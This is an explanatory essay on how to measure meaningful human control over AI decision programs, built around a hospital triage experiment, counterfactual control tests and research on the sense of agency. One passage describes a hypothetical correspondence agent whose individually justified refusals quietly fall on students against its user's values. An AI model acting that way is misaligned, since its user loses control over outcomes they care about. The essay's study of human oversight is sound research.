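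The moral control score compares a patient's treatment with the participant's preferences but does not account for symptoms, which largely determine the treatment. In the worked example, the participant's preferences moved the nurse from home treatment to the ward, which is what moral control is supposed to achieve. But a ward bed always scores 0, so the decision counts as unrelated to the participant's values. A married patient with mild symptoms, whose other characteristics add nothing, shows a second problem. A preference for married people raises this patient's own score from 1 to 1.2, which still means home treatment. That decision gets a moral control score of −1, although the program applied the preference correctly and the patient hardly needed a bed.

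The published figures for the spread of the moral scores are also odd. The standard deviation for the advice round is 0.98 on a scale from −1 to +1, which would mean that nearly every participant averaged close to one extreme or the other over 16 decisions. This is hard to believe when every ward bed scores 0. The figure may be a misprint, or the researchers may have calculated the scores differently from how they describe.

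Moral load was lower in the instructed round than in each of the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. Part of this difference may come from the wording of the statements, because three of the four are about choices the participant made, and in the instructed round the program made them all. The fourth, about feeling responsible for the patients' well-being, would be more informative, but the researchers report only the average of the four.

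Participants also liked the instructed round least and found it the least believable. Several told the experiment leader that they felt less involved. The paper gives p-values below 0.001 for liking and believability, but its test statistics correspond to about 0.006 and 0.009, which are still significant. Participants found the task about equally difficult in each round.

### Were the measures sensitive?

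Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that their measurements of subjective control were sensitive enough to detect differences between the team designs. They cite as evidence that participants found the instructed round less believable, less engaging and less morally demanding. But these differences come from the questions about believability, liking and moral load, and from remarks to the experiment leader. The two measures they had introduced for subjective control, the four statements and the contentment ratings, showed no significant difference. They also say that people were more likely to be discontent with decisions in the instructed design, but their own test of contentment doesn't support this.

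If moral load were counted as part of subjective control, because both concern what the person experiences, it would be unclear whether a low load meant more control or less. A physician may feel little moral load because a program has taken over much of their role, or because they gave it careful instructions and trust it to carry them out. The first physician probably feels less in control than usual, and the second may feel more.

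The researchers also cite an earlier TNO experiment to support their view that instructing a program in advance contributes little to meaningful human control. In that experiment, reported in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), medical experts tended to distance themselves from decisions the program had made. This is evidence about how people feel when a program decides for them, but it doesn't show that the four control statements can detect that feeling.

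The compliance measure detected differences, but it is unclear how far these reflected differences in control. The researchers accept that their measure of moral control was not sensitive enough. Other measures have detected an effect of team design. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) combined survey answers and logged behaviour into a single score for meaningful human control. The score was higher when the agent left more decisions to people.

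### The limits the researchers acknowledge

Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They concede that the statement about a good distribution of care may not be a good indicator of subjective control, and they thank a reviewer for pointing out its problems. Participants with little or no control over the program could still agree that it had distributed care well, and others might have thought only of the decisions they made themselves.

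The researchers were also surprised that participants who found the task difficult reported a good overview and little time pressure. Some told the experiment leader they were unsure whether they had done the right thing. The researchers suspect that the rating scales are partly responsible, because people fill them in from memory rather than while making the decision. Questions during the task would disrupt it, so they suggest reconstructing the situation afterwards, having the participant make the decision again, and then holding an open interview. They would also add questions about trust in the program.

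The researchers acknowledge that their measure of normative control relied on only one expert, who judged each patient in isolation. The guidelines call for intensive care for a severely ill but fairly fit patient who might survive on the ward, but a participant who expects worse cases may save the bed for one of them. The researchers believe that many participants planned ahead like this and that it improved compliance for the group as a whole, but they admit that their design can't show whether participants did so or whether it helped. Participants also chose the order in which they saw their patients, so two people with the same series could have different numbers of free beds when they reached the same patient.

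The researchers attribute the moral scores mainly to how they asked about values. They think direct questions about age or marital status don't make people reflect deeply, and that a dialogue or a more immersive situation would work better. They also suggest that the patient cards may have been too abstract to bring out moral feelings, or that participants had no moral beliefs about these characteristics. They don't report how many participants said that any of the four characteristics should matter. If most said that none should, one would expect scores near zero.

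Better questions about values would be useful but not enough. Even with a perfect record of what the participant believes, the nurse who had been moved to the ward because of the participant's values would still score 0.

The researchers also warn that 21 highly educated people without medical training are a small and unusual group. Experienced physicians might have exercised more control because they wouldn't have had to learn triage and a new program at the same time. The researchers therefore advise against assuming that the team designs would have the same effects in a real hospital.

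### Reliability and distinctness

Before asking whether three measures capture three different things, it helps to know whether each of them measures anything consistently. For a questionnaire, psychologists often use Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how well the answers to its items go together. If the items vary about equally, it is roughly

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.8, which researchers usually consider good. With an average correlation of 0.1, alpha falls to about 0.31, and the total score means very little.

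Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, show why this is worth checking. They developed two questionnaires about working with an AI partner and tested them in three studies with 409 people. Most of the scales were reliable. But a three-item scale about the participant's own contribution to the team, whose wording gave no sign of a problem, had an alpha of only 0.37 in one condition, which means the average correlation between its items was only about 0.16.

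Van den Bosch and colleagues don't report alpha for their control statements or for moral load. The invented participant who scored 3 in both the solo and the instructed round shows how answers to the control statements could offset each other. When a program takes over, workload and satisfaction with the results may both fall, and an average of the two would hide both changes.

Attig and colleagues' results suggest another reason why felt control might not have differed. In one of their studies, participants played a cooperative card game with another person and with two programs, one of which was hard to follow. Participants rated their partner's contribution at 4.4 out of 6 for the human but only 2.4 for the hard-to-follow program. They rated their own contribution about the same in each case, at 4.5 with the human, 4.6 with the hard-to-follow program and 4.7 with the other program. People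 also judge their own decisions in two of the four triage statements, so their answers to those may likewise change little with what the program does.

Showing that measures are distinct requires a further check, which psychologists call discriminant validity. Measures of different things may correlate, but not so strongly that one could replace the other. Attig and colleagues compared their scale for how cooperative a partner seems with several related measures. It correlated 0.74 on average with how competent the partner seemed and 0.53 with how useful it was. They had expected weaker correlations with the less closely related measures, and they note that giving people many questionnaires in one session can inflate correlations.

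The triage experiment is better protected against this problem because its three scores came from different sources: the participants' ratings, the nurse's judgements and a calculation based on stated values. But Van den Bosch and colleagues do not report correlations between the scores. With 21 participants, these would have been imprecise. Even an observed correlation of zero would have had a 95% confidence interval from about −0.43 to +0.43.

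Unreliable measures would have made the correlations even harder to interpret, because random error makes the things being measured look less related than they are. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If felt control and compliance really correlated at 0.8 but each measure had a reliability of 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.4 and might wrongly conclude that the two are largely separate.

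The experiment does not establish that normative and subjective control are distinct. Compliance differed between the rounds while measured felt control did not, but this is good evidence for the distinction only if the measure of felt control is known to work. Otherwise, felt control may have changed along with compliance without the four statements detecting it. The distinction therefore still rests on argument and on cases such as Eva's and Bram's.

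## Does following the rules or matching a person's values prove control?

Bram's screen was frozen all night, but the program assigned every bed as the guideline and his own values required. An inspector who saw only the results would have praised him for them. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that a team can follow the norms by coincidence, without deliberate human control, so they call compliance a "weak measure" of normative control. Moral control has the same problem, because a program can match a physician's values even if the physician never supplied them.

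### Luck and built-in compliance

Van den Bosch and colleagues reply that "systematic and sustained alignment" with norms generally does demonstrate control, especially if there is other evidence, such as the person's own explanations.

This is a good reply to the worry about luck. A program that ignores the guideline but complies half the time by chance will comply in ten cases in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and in at least 80 of 100 cases less than once in a billion. But the chance rate depends on how many options the guideline allows. With three possible treatments, a physician who chose at random would comply in a third of cases if the guideline accepted one treatment per patient, and in two thirds if it accepted two. The 54% compliance in the triage experiment is hard to judge because the researchers don't report this rate.

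The reply is much weaker if someone built the compliance into the system. Bram's program could have complied for a year while his screen stayed frozen. A long record shows that something keeps the team within the rules, but not that the physician does. If a team under the physician's control and a program with fixed settings would both comply in 80% of cases, even 10,000 cases favour neither explanation.

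The person's explanations don't always help either. Eva could sincerely describe in detail how she adjusted the priorities every hour, even though her changes had no effect. Her account would be useful only if someone compared it with a log of what the program did after each change.

A decision can also be right for reasons that have nothing to do with why the system made it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a hiring program that advises against an applicant because of her skin colour. She later turns out to have forged her diploma. Rejecting her was correct, but the program would also have advised against an honest applicant with the same skin colour.

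### Changing the instruction

We can find out by asking what would have happened if things had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. In one of their examples, someone watches Federer reach match point against Nadal in a Wimbledon final and turns off the television, sure that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final. Federer then wins the real match as well. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

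The test for control is whether the team would have acted differently if the person had instructed it differently. In an invented example, two physicians, Lotte and Sem, work at hospitals with the same rule: if two equally ill patients need one bed, the younger gets it. Lotte's program takes the rule from her instructions, while Sem's has the rule written into its code and ignores his instructions. Both programs sometimes misread patient records, and each follows the rule in 80 of 100 cases.

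The hospitals then change the rule so that the bed goes to whoever has waited longer. Both physicians type in the new rule, and testers run the same 100 pairs of patients through each program again. In 50 of the pairs, the younger patient has also waited longer, so the old and new rules agree. Suppose each program errs equally often on pairs where the rules agree and pairs where they disagree, and Lotte's is as accurate with the new rule as with the old one.

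| | Lotte's team | Sem's team |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the old rule, before the change | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Compliance with the new rule, after the change | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Pairs where the rules agree | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Pairs where the rules conflict | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

Before the change, both programs gave the bed to the patient who had waited longer in 10 of the 50 pairs where the rules conflict. After the change, Lotte's program did so in 40 pairs and Sem's still did so in 10. Lotte's instruction raised the share by 60 percentage points, while Sem's did not change it. This change in share is the measure of actual control introduced at the beginning.

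Testers should look for cases in which the old and new rules require different decisions. If the two rules had agreed in 90 of the 100 pairs, Sem's team would have complied with the new rule in 74 cases, and an auditor might have attributed the small drop to early problems with the change.

A test of the physician's control should change only the physician's instruction. If the supplier had sent both hospitals a software update containing the new rule, both teams would have changed even if their physicians were asleep. Asking the physician for a change is also better than waiting for one, because a physician such as Noor may be able to enforce a rule but refuse to do so.

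Perceptual Control Theory has a related procedure, the Test for the Controlled Variable. As *To Mix or Not To Mix?* describes it, a researcher guesses which variable a person is controlling, disturbs it, and watches whether the person removes the effect. If the effect remains, the guess was wrong. *Living Control Systems*, which applies the theory to honeybees, holds that the only way to identify a controlled variable is to disturb it. In a simulated hospital, testers could secretly alter the program so that older patients start getting beds they shouldn't. Lotte would pass if she noticed and restored compliance. This test is more demanding than one that changes an instruction, because she must also monitor the results.

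### What such tests look like in practice

Software makes these tests fairly easy, because testers can run the same patients twice with different instructions. Under the formula from the triage experiment, the nursing-home nurse scored 2.6 and got a ward bed when the participant favoured older patients, women, married people and care workers. If the participant had favoured single people instead of married people, she would have scored 2.2 and still got the bed. If the participant had also favoured men instead of women, she would have scored 1.8 and gone home. A tester who reversed only one preference for one patient could wrongly conclude that the participant's values had no influence, so the test needs many patients, including some close to a threshold.

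*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) ran similar tests on language models, prompting them to make triage decisions with a high setting, a low setting or no setting for values such as fairness. The low setting is important because a model that treats patients fairly when told to might have done so anyway. Only telling it to care less about fairness shows whether it was following instructions.

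*ALIGN* (2025) reports a case in which instructions did change the model's decision. A thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. Without special instructions, the model treated the thief first. When told to give great weight to what people morally deserve, it treated the other person first, citing that person's greater "moral merit". The user had real control over that decision, whether or not moral merit should count in an emergency room.

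*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) uses a more exact version of the test. Models triage 1,248 variants of clinical cases, once with no stated priority and once with each of seven statements about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily. If missing an emergency is nine times as bad, the model should refer anyone whose chance of having one is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The researchers also ask each model for its own probability estimates and calculate which ratio best explains its decisions, which they can then compare with the ratio they stated. A model with poor medical judgement can still pass, which is appropriate because the test is of control.

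Testing individual decisions may not be enough to prove control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a program that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines some meetings. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a slot already being taken, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students seeking supervision, who tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares a lot about mentoring and would object to this pattern. A suitable test would be to tell the program that mentoring comes first, then check whether it declines a smaller share of student requests in the following weeks.

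Behaviour also cannot show everything that meaningful human control requires. In driving simulator experiments, Suryana found that behavioural data captured some aspects of tracking but were not enough on their own to infer tracing. Lotte's results show that her instructions work, but they don't show whether she understands the program's limits or accepts responsibility for what it does.

### What counts as compliance?

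The examples so far assume that everyone can tell whether a decision follows the rules. Lotte's rule is easy to check, but real guidelines often aren't. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that denying intensive care to a severely ill patient may violate the triage guidelines by withholding essential care. Giving it to a moderately ill patient may also violate them, because someone sicker may need the bed later.

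A physician may also break a rule for one patient to help others, as some participants in the triage experiment may have done. Suppose one intensive care bed is left, and the physician saves it by sending a severely ill but fit patient to the ward. A frail patient who would die without intensive care then arrives and gets the bed. Both patients survive. If the physician had followed the rule for the first patient, the second would have died on the ward. An expert who judged each patient separately would count one violation either way, because one severely ill patient ends up on the ward. But the purpose given in the participants' instructions was to allocate care so that "good is done for as many people as possible", and only saving the bed did that.

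Experts who judge such decisions should therefore know how many beds were free and what the physician expected. It also helps to ask what the physician would have done with three free beds. If the physician would then have sent the fit patient to intensive care, the exception was a response to scarcity. If not, the physician may have misread the guideline.

Using several experts helps in two ways. If there is a right answer and each expert finds it 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three will find it about 90% of the time. Their disagreements also show where the guideline is unclear. Raw agreement can be misleading, however, because people who call most decisions compliant will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

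κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two nurses judge the same 100 decisions, each calls 80 of them compliant, and they agree on 74. If each had picked 80 at random, they would still agree on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A compliance score based on one nurse's verdicts would therefore depend heavily on which nurse the researchers asked.

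A low kappa may mean that the nurses need better training, or that the guideline has no single correct reading. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that even experts may not converge on consistent preferences, and that there may be no single set that is consistent across everyone involved. In that case, adding more experts won't produce a right answer. It would be more honest to report compliance only for the decisions the experts agree on and list the others as disputed.

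### Finding out what a person values

Moral control doesn't even have a guideline to consult. The simplest way to learn people's values is to ask them, as Van den Bosch and colleagues did. They asked whether a characteristic should matter and in which direction, but not how much, so the program gave marital status the same weight whether a participant considered it a tie-breaker or the most important thing about a patient.

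Choices between concrete cases force people to make trade-offs. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, and why. They needed to ask why because different values can lead to the same choice. Someone who picks a mother of 30 over a childless man of 60 may care about age, dependants or gender, and a program that infers the wrong reason will misapply the choice to the next pair.

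People also change their minds. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated some kidney comparisons over ten sessions and found that participants' answers were unstable. It warns that AI tools based on such answers may make decisions that don't fit people's values. Instability also limits how closely any program can match a person's choices. If a physician reverses 15 of 100 choices between March and April, a program that perfectly reproduces the March choices will match only 85 of the April ones, but that doesn't mean the physician has lost any control over the program.

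Deliberation might give more considered answers. Van den Bosch and colleagues recommend dialogue for this reason, though they haven't tested it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes a cycle in which people state their values, see how the system applies them, and revise what they said. For example, a person with a stricter standard of confidentiality than their employer may not notice that the system follows the employer's until they read what it has sent.

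People may adapt their values to the system. A physician who reviews a program's decisions every week may come to find them reasonable, and the program will then match the physician's values because it shaped them. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite a study in which people kept some trust in an AI teammate after it recommended something unethical, and suggest that rationalisation may be part of the reason. Researchers could check for this by randomly assigning physicians programs with different initial settings. If the physicians' stated values move towards those of their assigned program, a good match is weak evidence of moral control.

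Immersive scenarios are meant to bring out the emotions that questionnaires miss. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest using film clips or live actors. Several of their participants found some triage decisions oppressive, so even a simple simulation can create moral pressure. But they asked about values in an ordinary questionnaire, so their experiment doesn't show whether immersion would give better answers. It may not, because a weeping relative could move a physician to favour a patient, and the physician may think the next morning that this was a mistake.

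None of these methods is clearly best. For a program that will triage real patients, it seems sensible to give people concrete choices, repeat them on different days, ask for reasons, and then show people what the program would do with their answers.

### When reasons don't settle the choice

Even a complete and stable record of someone's values may not determine what the team should do. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination, meaning that the reasons establish neither that one option is better than another nor that the two are equally good.

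The standard example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers should settle the matter, and for most people it wouldn't. More information or computing power would not settle it either.

Kozlovski thinks such cases are common and that accounts of tracking have overlooked them. In one of his examples, an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could give each reason a number and calculate the best response, but he considers this absurd because the numbers would measure something that has no unit.

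He says the same objection applies to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale if a reason's place on it is a numerical score. This seems less convincing, because their scale orders reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour, which doesn't require a common unit of moral importance. But the scale doesn't help when the competing reasons are equally close, such as two patients' claims to the same bed.

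The triage program has the problem Kozlovski describes. It gives every patient a single number, so any patient must score higher than, lower than or the same as another. In the divided round, it treated scores within half a point of each other as a sign that a human should decide. Under the guideline values, and with nothing else affecting their scores, an unfit patient of 70 with severe symptoms scores 2.8 and a fit patient of 30 with moderate symptoms scores 2.2. Reasonable physicians could disagree about which of them should get the last ward bed, but their scores differ by 0.6, so the program would not have treated the choice as close. It would have alerted the physician only because it had no ward bed for one of them. It would have treated a choice between two nearly identical patients as close, even though tossing a coin might be fine in that case.

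Kozlovski discusses two ways of choosing in such cases, without deciding between them. The first is to make the standard more precise. A hospital that wants to do the most good could define this as saving the most lives or the most years of life, and either definition might settle the choice. The second comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A person can then commit to one option, and that commitment creates a new reason for it.

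Both suggest that moral control here could mean that the physician can choose the definition or make the commitment, and that the team follows. A program can match the physician's values whichever patient it picks, so a match proves even less about control than usual. We can still use the counterfactual test by asking the physician to commit to the other option and checking which patient gets the bed.

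The doctor must also know that there was a choice to make. Kozlovski imagines a program that recommends giving an organ to one of two patients and cites a single factor, such as the patient's age. The doctor can't justify the decision by that factor alone, because other factors favoured the second patient. Doctors who see that several options are reasonable may also stop questioning the recommendation and gradually lose ownership of their decisions.

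One proposal is for programs to make no recommendation in such cases, but they would be much less useful if such cases are common. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that AI agents can't identify incommensurable options, and that even if they could, people shouldn't take back every hard choice. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver, for example, would be dangerous. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds that the people affected by a system often have different interests and unequal power, and argues that they should deliberate about hard choices during development instead of leaving them to developers.

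A physician could also settle such choices in advance, for example by telling the program to draw lots whenever neither patient has the stronger claim. The physician would then have moral control over how the program decides, though not over which patient is chosen. But someone would still have to identify the cases where neither claim is stronger, and a score can't identify them.

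## What is the feeling of agency, and how is it measured?

Testers can check normative and moral control by changing an instruction and watching what the team does, but subjective control is an experience, so they can't check it this way. Psychologists study that experience as the sense of agency, mostly in experiments where someone presses a key and hears a tone less than a second later. These experiments are very different from a night of triage, but they show that the sense of agency has several sources, and that people can feel that they did something without judging that they did it, or the reverse.

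### The comparator model

Suppose the physician drags a patient's card across the screen from the waiting list to the ward. The comparator model, one of the theories reviewed by Moore and Obhi (2012), in *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency*, explains in four steps why this feels like the physician's own doing:

1. The motor system sends a command to the hand and keeps a copy of it, called the efference copy.
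2. From this copy, the brain predicts how the hand will move and what the physician will see, in this case a card sliding to the right. It has learned from experience which movements have which effects.
3. Signals from the eyes and the hand show what actually happens.
4. The brain compares the prediction with these signals. If they match, the physician has a sense of having moved the card. If the card jumps to the left, they don't match, and the movement seems to come from somewhere else.

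This comparator compares what happened with a prediction, rather than with a desired setting as a thermostat does, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether the person likes the result.

The comparator model fits the observation that people feel the effects of their own movements less intensely than those of passive ones, and the fact that people are most aware of their agency when something goes wrong. But it depends on a motor command. If a physician sets the program's priorities at six in the evening and the program assigns a bed at three in the morning, the physician's motor system has sent no command from which that assignment could be predicted. The model can explain why the physician feels they typed the instructions, but it can hardly explain any feeling of having assigned the bed.

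### Agency as an inference

The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people infer afterwards whether they caused something, much as they infer the cause of any other event. In his theory, a person experiences an action as willed if a thought about it came first (priority), the thought fits the action (consistency), and no other cause is more plausible (exclusivity).

Eva could easily meet all three conditions even though her changes to the program had no effect. She thought about the new priorities before the patients moved, their movement seemed to fit what she wanted, and nothing on her screen suggested another cause.

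*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wegner and two colleagues created an illusion of control. A participant in a smock kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter standing behind them reached forward through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms, particularly when they heard the instruction for each movement beforehand. The comparator model doesn't explain these reports, because the participants' motor systems had sent no commands to those arms.

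Inference also seems to affect the feeling of agency when a machine acts. In *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, Nakashima and Kumada (2020) had 27 people press a key to stop a circle moving across a screen, then rate from 1 to 100 to what extent they had stopped it themselves. In three quarters of the trials, the circle stopped automatically whatever they did. Participants knew this would happen in some trials, but not which ones. In the automatic trials, they gave higher ratings when the circle slowed down gradually than when it stopped abruptly, and when there was a visible target to stop it in. A gradual stop matches the timing of a single key press less closely, so if participants had simply compared the result with what they predicted, it should have lowered their ratings. Nakashima and Kumada conclude that participants were probably interpreting what they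 saw. When the key really did stop the circle, the gradual stop and the target both lowered the ratings, perhaps because they made it harder to tell whether the participant or the automation had stopped it.

### Combining the cues

In the comparator model, the sense of agency depends on motor predictions that the brain makes before the effect occurs. In Wegner's theory, it instead comes from a general-purpose inference after the event, and the motor system has no special role.

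Moore, Wegner and the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard later proposed a compromise, in which the brain uses motor predictions, external evidence and perhaps other cues, and relies most on whichever is most reliable. In the standard mathematical version, each cue's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its variance, which measures how noisy the cue is. If motor prediction has a variance of 1 and the external evidence a variance of 4, their weights are 80% and 20%. If an erratic delay between click and response raises the variance of motor prediction to 16, its weight falls to 20% and the weight of the external evidence rises to 80%.

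A physician who moves cards by hand would then rely mainly on motor prediction, while one who gives instructions in advance would have to rely on what the screen shows and what they believe about the program. The second physician's sense of agency should therefore be easier to mislead.

Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, add ease of choosing, a cue that arises before the action. A physician who hesitates for a minute between two equally deserving patients may feel less agency over the decision than one who faces an obvious case, even though both enter their decision with the same click.

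### Feeling and judgement

The neurologist Matthis Synofzik and his colleagues distinguish the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling is present during the action, before any reflection, and mostly stays in the background. The judgement is a belief people form afterwards, when they consider whether they caused an outcome.

What happens after an action affects the usual measure of the feeling of agency as well as the judgement, so the feeling and the judgement don't divide neatly between the comparator and inference. Many researchers use the terms roughly according to this division, which would let a defender of the comparator model reply that the participants in smocks were only reporting judgements.

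Researchers measure the judgement of agency by asking people to rate how much they caused something or felt in control. The feeling of agency is harder to measure because asking about it makes people reflect. Many researchers therefore measure it indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

### The clock and the estimate

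Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) reported the effect in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, using a method that Benjamin Libet had developed to study intentions. Nine participants watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. In some blocks of trials, they pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been when they pressed it. In others, they heard a tone and did the same for the tone. These blocks showed how accurately people time each event on its own. The researchers then made the key press produce a tone 250 milliseconds later, and participants again reported the time of either the press or the tone.

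On average, participants judged a key press to be 6 ms later than it was when it occurred alone, and 21 ms later when a tone followed. They judged the tone to be 15 ms late when it occurred alone, and 31 ms early when their key press caused it. Based on the judgements of each event alone, the 250 ms interval between press and tone should have seemed to last 250 + 15 − 6 = 259 ms. When the press caused the tone, the interval seemed to last 250 − 31 − 21 = 198 ms. The binding effect is the difference of 61 ms, or less than one and a half of the minute divisions on the clock face.

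The experiment also included involuntary movements. A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made the participant's hand twitch, and a tone followed. As a control, a pulse elsewhere on the head made a click but no twitch. The table shows the same calculation for each case.

| First event | Interval expected from separate judgements | Interval when the tone followed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 259 ms | 198 ms | −61 ms |
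| Click without movement | 233 ms | 232 ms | −1 ms |
| Involuntary twitch | 182 ms | 240 ms | +58 ms |

Voluntary actions and their effects seemed closer together in time, while involuntary movements and the tone seemed further apart. Haggard and colleagues concluded that the brain has a specific mechanism for binding intentional actions to their effects. In a second experiment with twelve people, they varied the delay between the key press and the tone. The perceived time of the tone shifted towards the key press by 97 ms at a delay of 250 ms, but by only 35 ms at 450 ms and 11 ms at 650 ms.

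Interval estimation is a simpler method, in which people estimate how many milliseconds passed between an action and its effect. If the real interval was 400 ms and someone says 340, the error is −60 ms. Interval estimation takes less time than the clock method and leaves people free to look at something else, but it doesn't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect has shifted. People may also misjudge any short interval, so researchers need a comparison, such as estimates for the same interval after a passive movement.

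Binding also gave researchers a way to test the two theories of agency. Moore and Obhi describe an experiment in which a key press produced a tone in 75% of trials in one condition and 50% in another. When no tone followed, participants perceived the key press as later in the 75% condition than in the 50% condition, so predicting the tone was enough to shift the perceived time of the press. In the 50% condition, they perceived the press as later when a tone followed than when it didn't, so an event after the press also affected when they thought they had pressed. Prediction and inference both contributed, as the compromise theory suggests.

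### Does binding measure agency?

Someone who presses a key and hears a tone has acted intentionally, but has also witnessed a cause and its effect. If people perceive any cause and effect as closer together in time than they are, binding shows only that they believe the two events are connected.

In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, the psychologist Marc Buehner tested this with three groups. One group caused a flash themselves, another saw a machine cause it, and a baseline group had neither cause. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time*, both causal groups expected the flash earlier than the baseline group did, and they didn't differ significantly from each other.

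A team led by Keisuke Suzuki and Warrick Roseboom used virtual reality in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). They reasoned that earlier experiments had compared voluntary and involuntary actions that also looked and felt different. A member of the team explains in the NeuroBanter blog post *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) that they wanted situations with and without intention that matched in every other way. Participants either pressed a virtual button or watched a virtual copy of their own arm press it. Binding was equally strong in both cases.

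The involuntary twitches seem to be good evidence against this view, since the twitch preceded the tone, yet people perceived the two as further apart. But *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* explains this result causally. If the brain believes that one event caused another, it adjusts the perceived interval towards the one it expects. People notice an involuntary twitch late, so the interval seems too short at first and the adjustment lengthens it. The averages in the table fit this explanation only partly. The difference between the key press and twitch intervals shrank from 77 ms to 42 ms, but the twitch interval also went from being the shorter of the two to the longer. An adjustment towards a single value wouldn't produce that reversal, though with nine participants it could be due to chance.

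Other experiments suggest that intention does matter. In one that Moore and Obhi describe, participants saw one disc hit another and launch it, or saw two discs move without touching. Either the participant or the computer set the first disc in motion. Binding appeared only when the participant started the first disc and it hit the second. Moore and Obhi conclude that binding requires both causality and intention.

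The virtual reality result is also in doubt. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, tried to reproduce it and found more compression when people acted than when they watched. A direct replication didn't produce the original result either. In the same year, however, *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* argued that earlier experiments had confounded intention with other causes of compression, and concluded that there was no evidence that intentional binding exists.

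Some results fall in between. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, adults and children as young as six perceived delays as shorter when an experimenter caused the effect than when nothing did, and shortest when they caused it themselves. Shiloh, White and Buehner's later paper, *The Role of Causality in Temporal Binding*, compares mechanical and intentional causes and reports evidence for an "intentional boost".

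The latest work makes binding look even less dependable as a measure of agency. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a 2026 virtual reality study, found no binding at any of three delays. At the two longer delays, passive movements produced more compression than active ones.

*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) compared binding with people's reported sense of agency. Participants held a motorised arm and used it to press virtual buttons, either alone, with another person, or with a computer that pulled their hand towards a button of its own choosing. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated their agency at 2.57 alone, 0.24 with a person and −2.24 with the computer. But their average estimates of the delay before the tone, which were used to measure binding, were 495, 518 and 488 ms, and did not differ significantly.

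Binding was still related to agency in this experiment. When two people shared control, those who said they had intentionally pressed the button gave shorter estimates, relative to their own solo trials, than those who said they hadn't. Woolford and Suzuki think binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the results of their movements. In a human pair, the person who led the movement could probably predict them better.

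Binding and reported agency do not always match in other settings either. Moore and Obhi report that people with schizophrenia, who often say they feel less in control of their actions, show stronger binding than others. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) found that binding falls as people learn, although people who perform better usually report more agency.

Most plausibly, binding depends largely on perceived causation and predictability, and intention also contributes, at least in some tasks. Strong or missing binding is therefore only weak evidence of whether a person feels like the agent.

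### Giving orders to a person

A triage program acts after the physician has finished, so experiments with a single key press leave out an important step, the second agent's action. Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, studied this step with pairs of people. The leader chose when to press a key that produced a tone, and the follower then pressed a second key as fast as possible. At the end of each trial, one of them estimated the interval either from the leader's key press to the tone or from the tone to the follower's key press.

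In the first experiment, 28 people took both roles in turn. They estimated both intervals as shorter when they were leaders than when they were followers. The researchers took this to mean that leaders had a feeling of agency over the follower's action as well as their own tone.

In the second experiment, with 23 people analysed, the follower's key press also produced a tone. Leaders again gave shorter estimates than followers for the first two intervals, but not for the interval between the follower's key press and its tone. Leaders seemed to feel that they had made the follower act, but not that they had caused the follower's tone.

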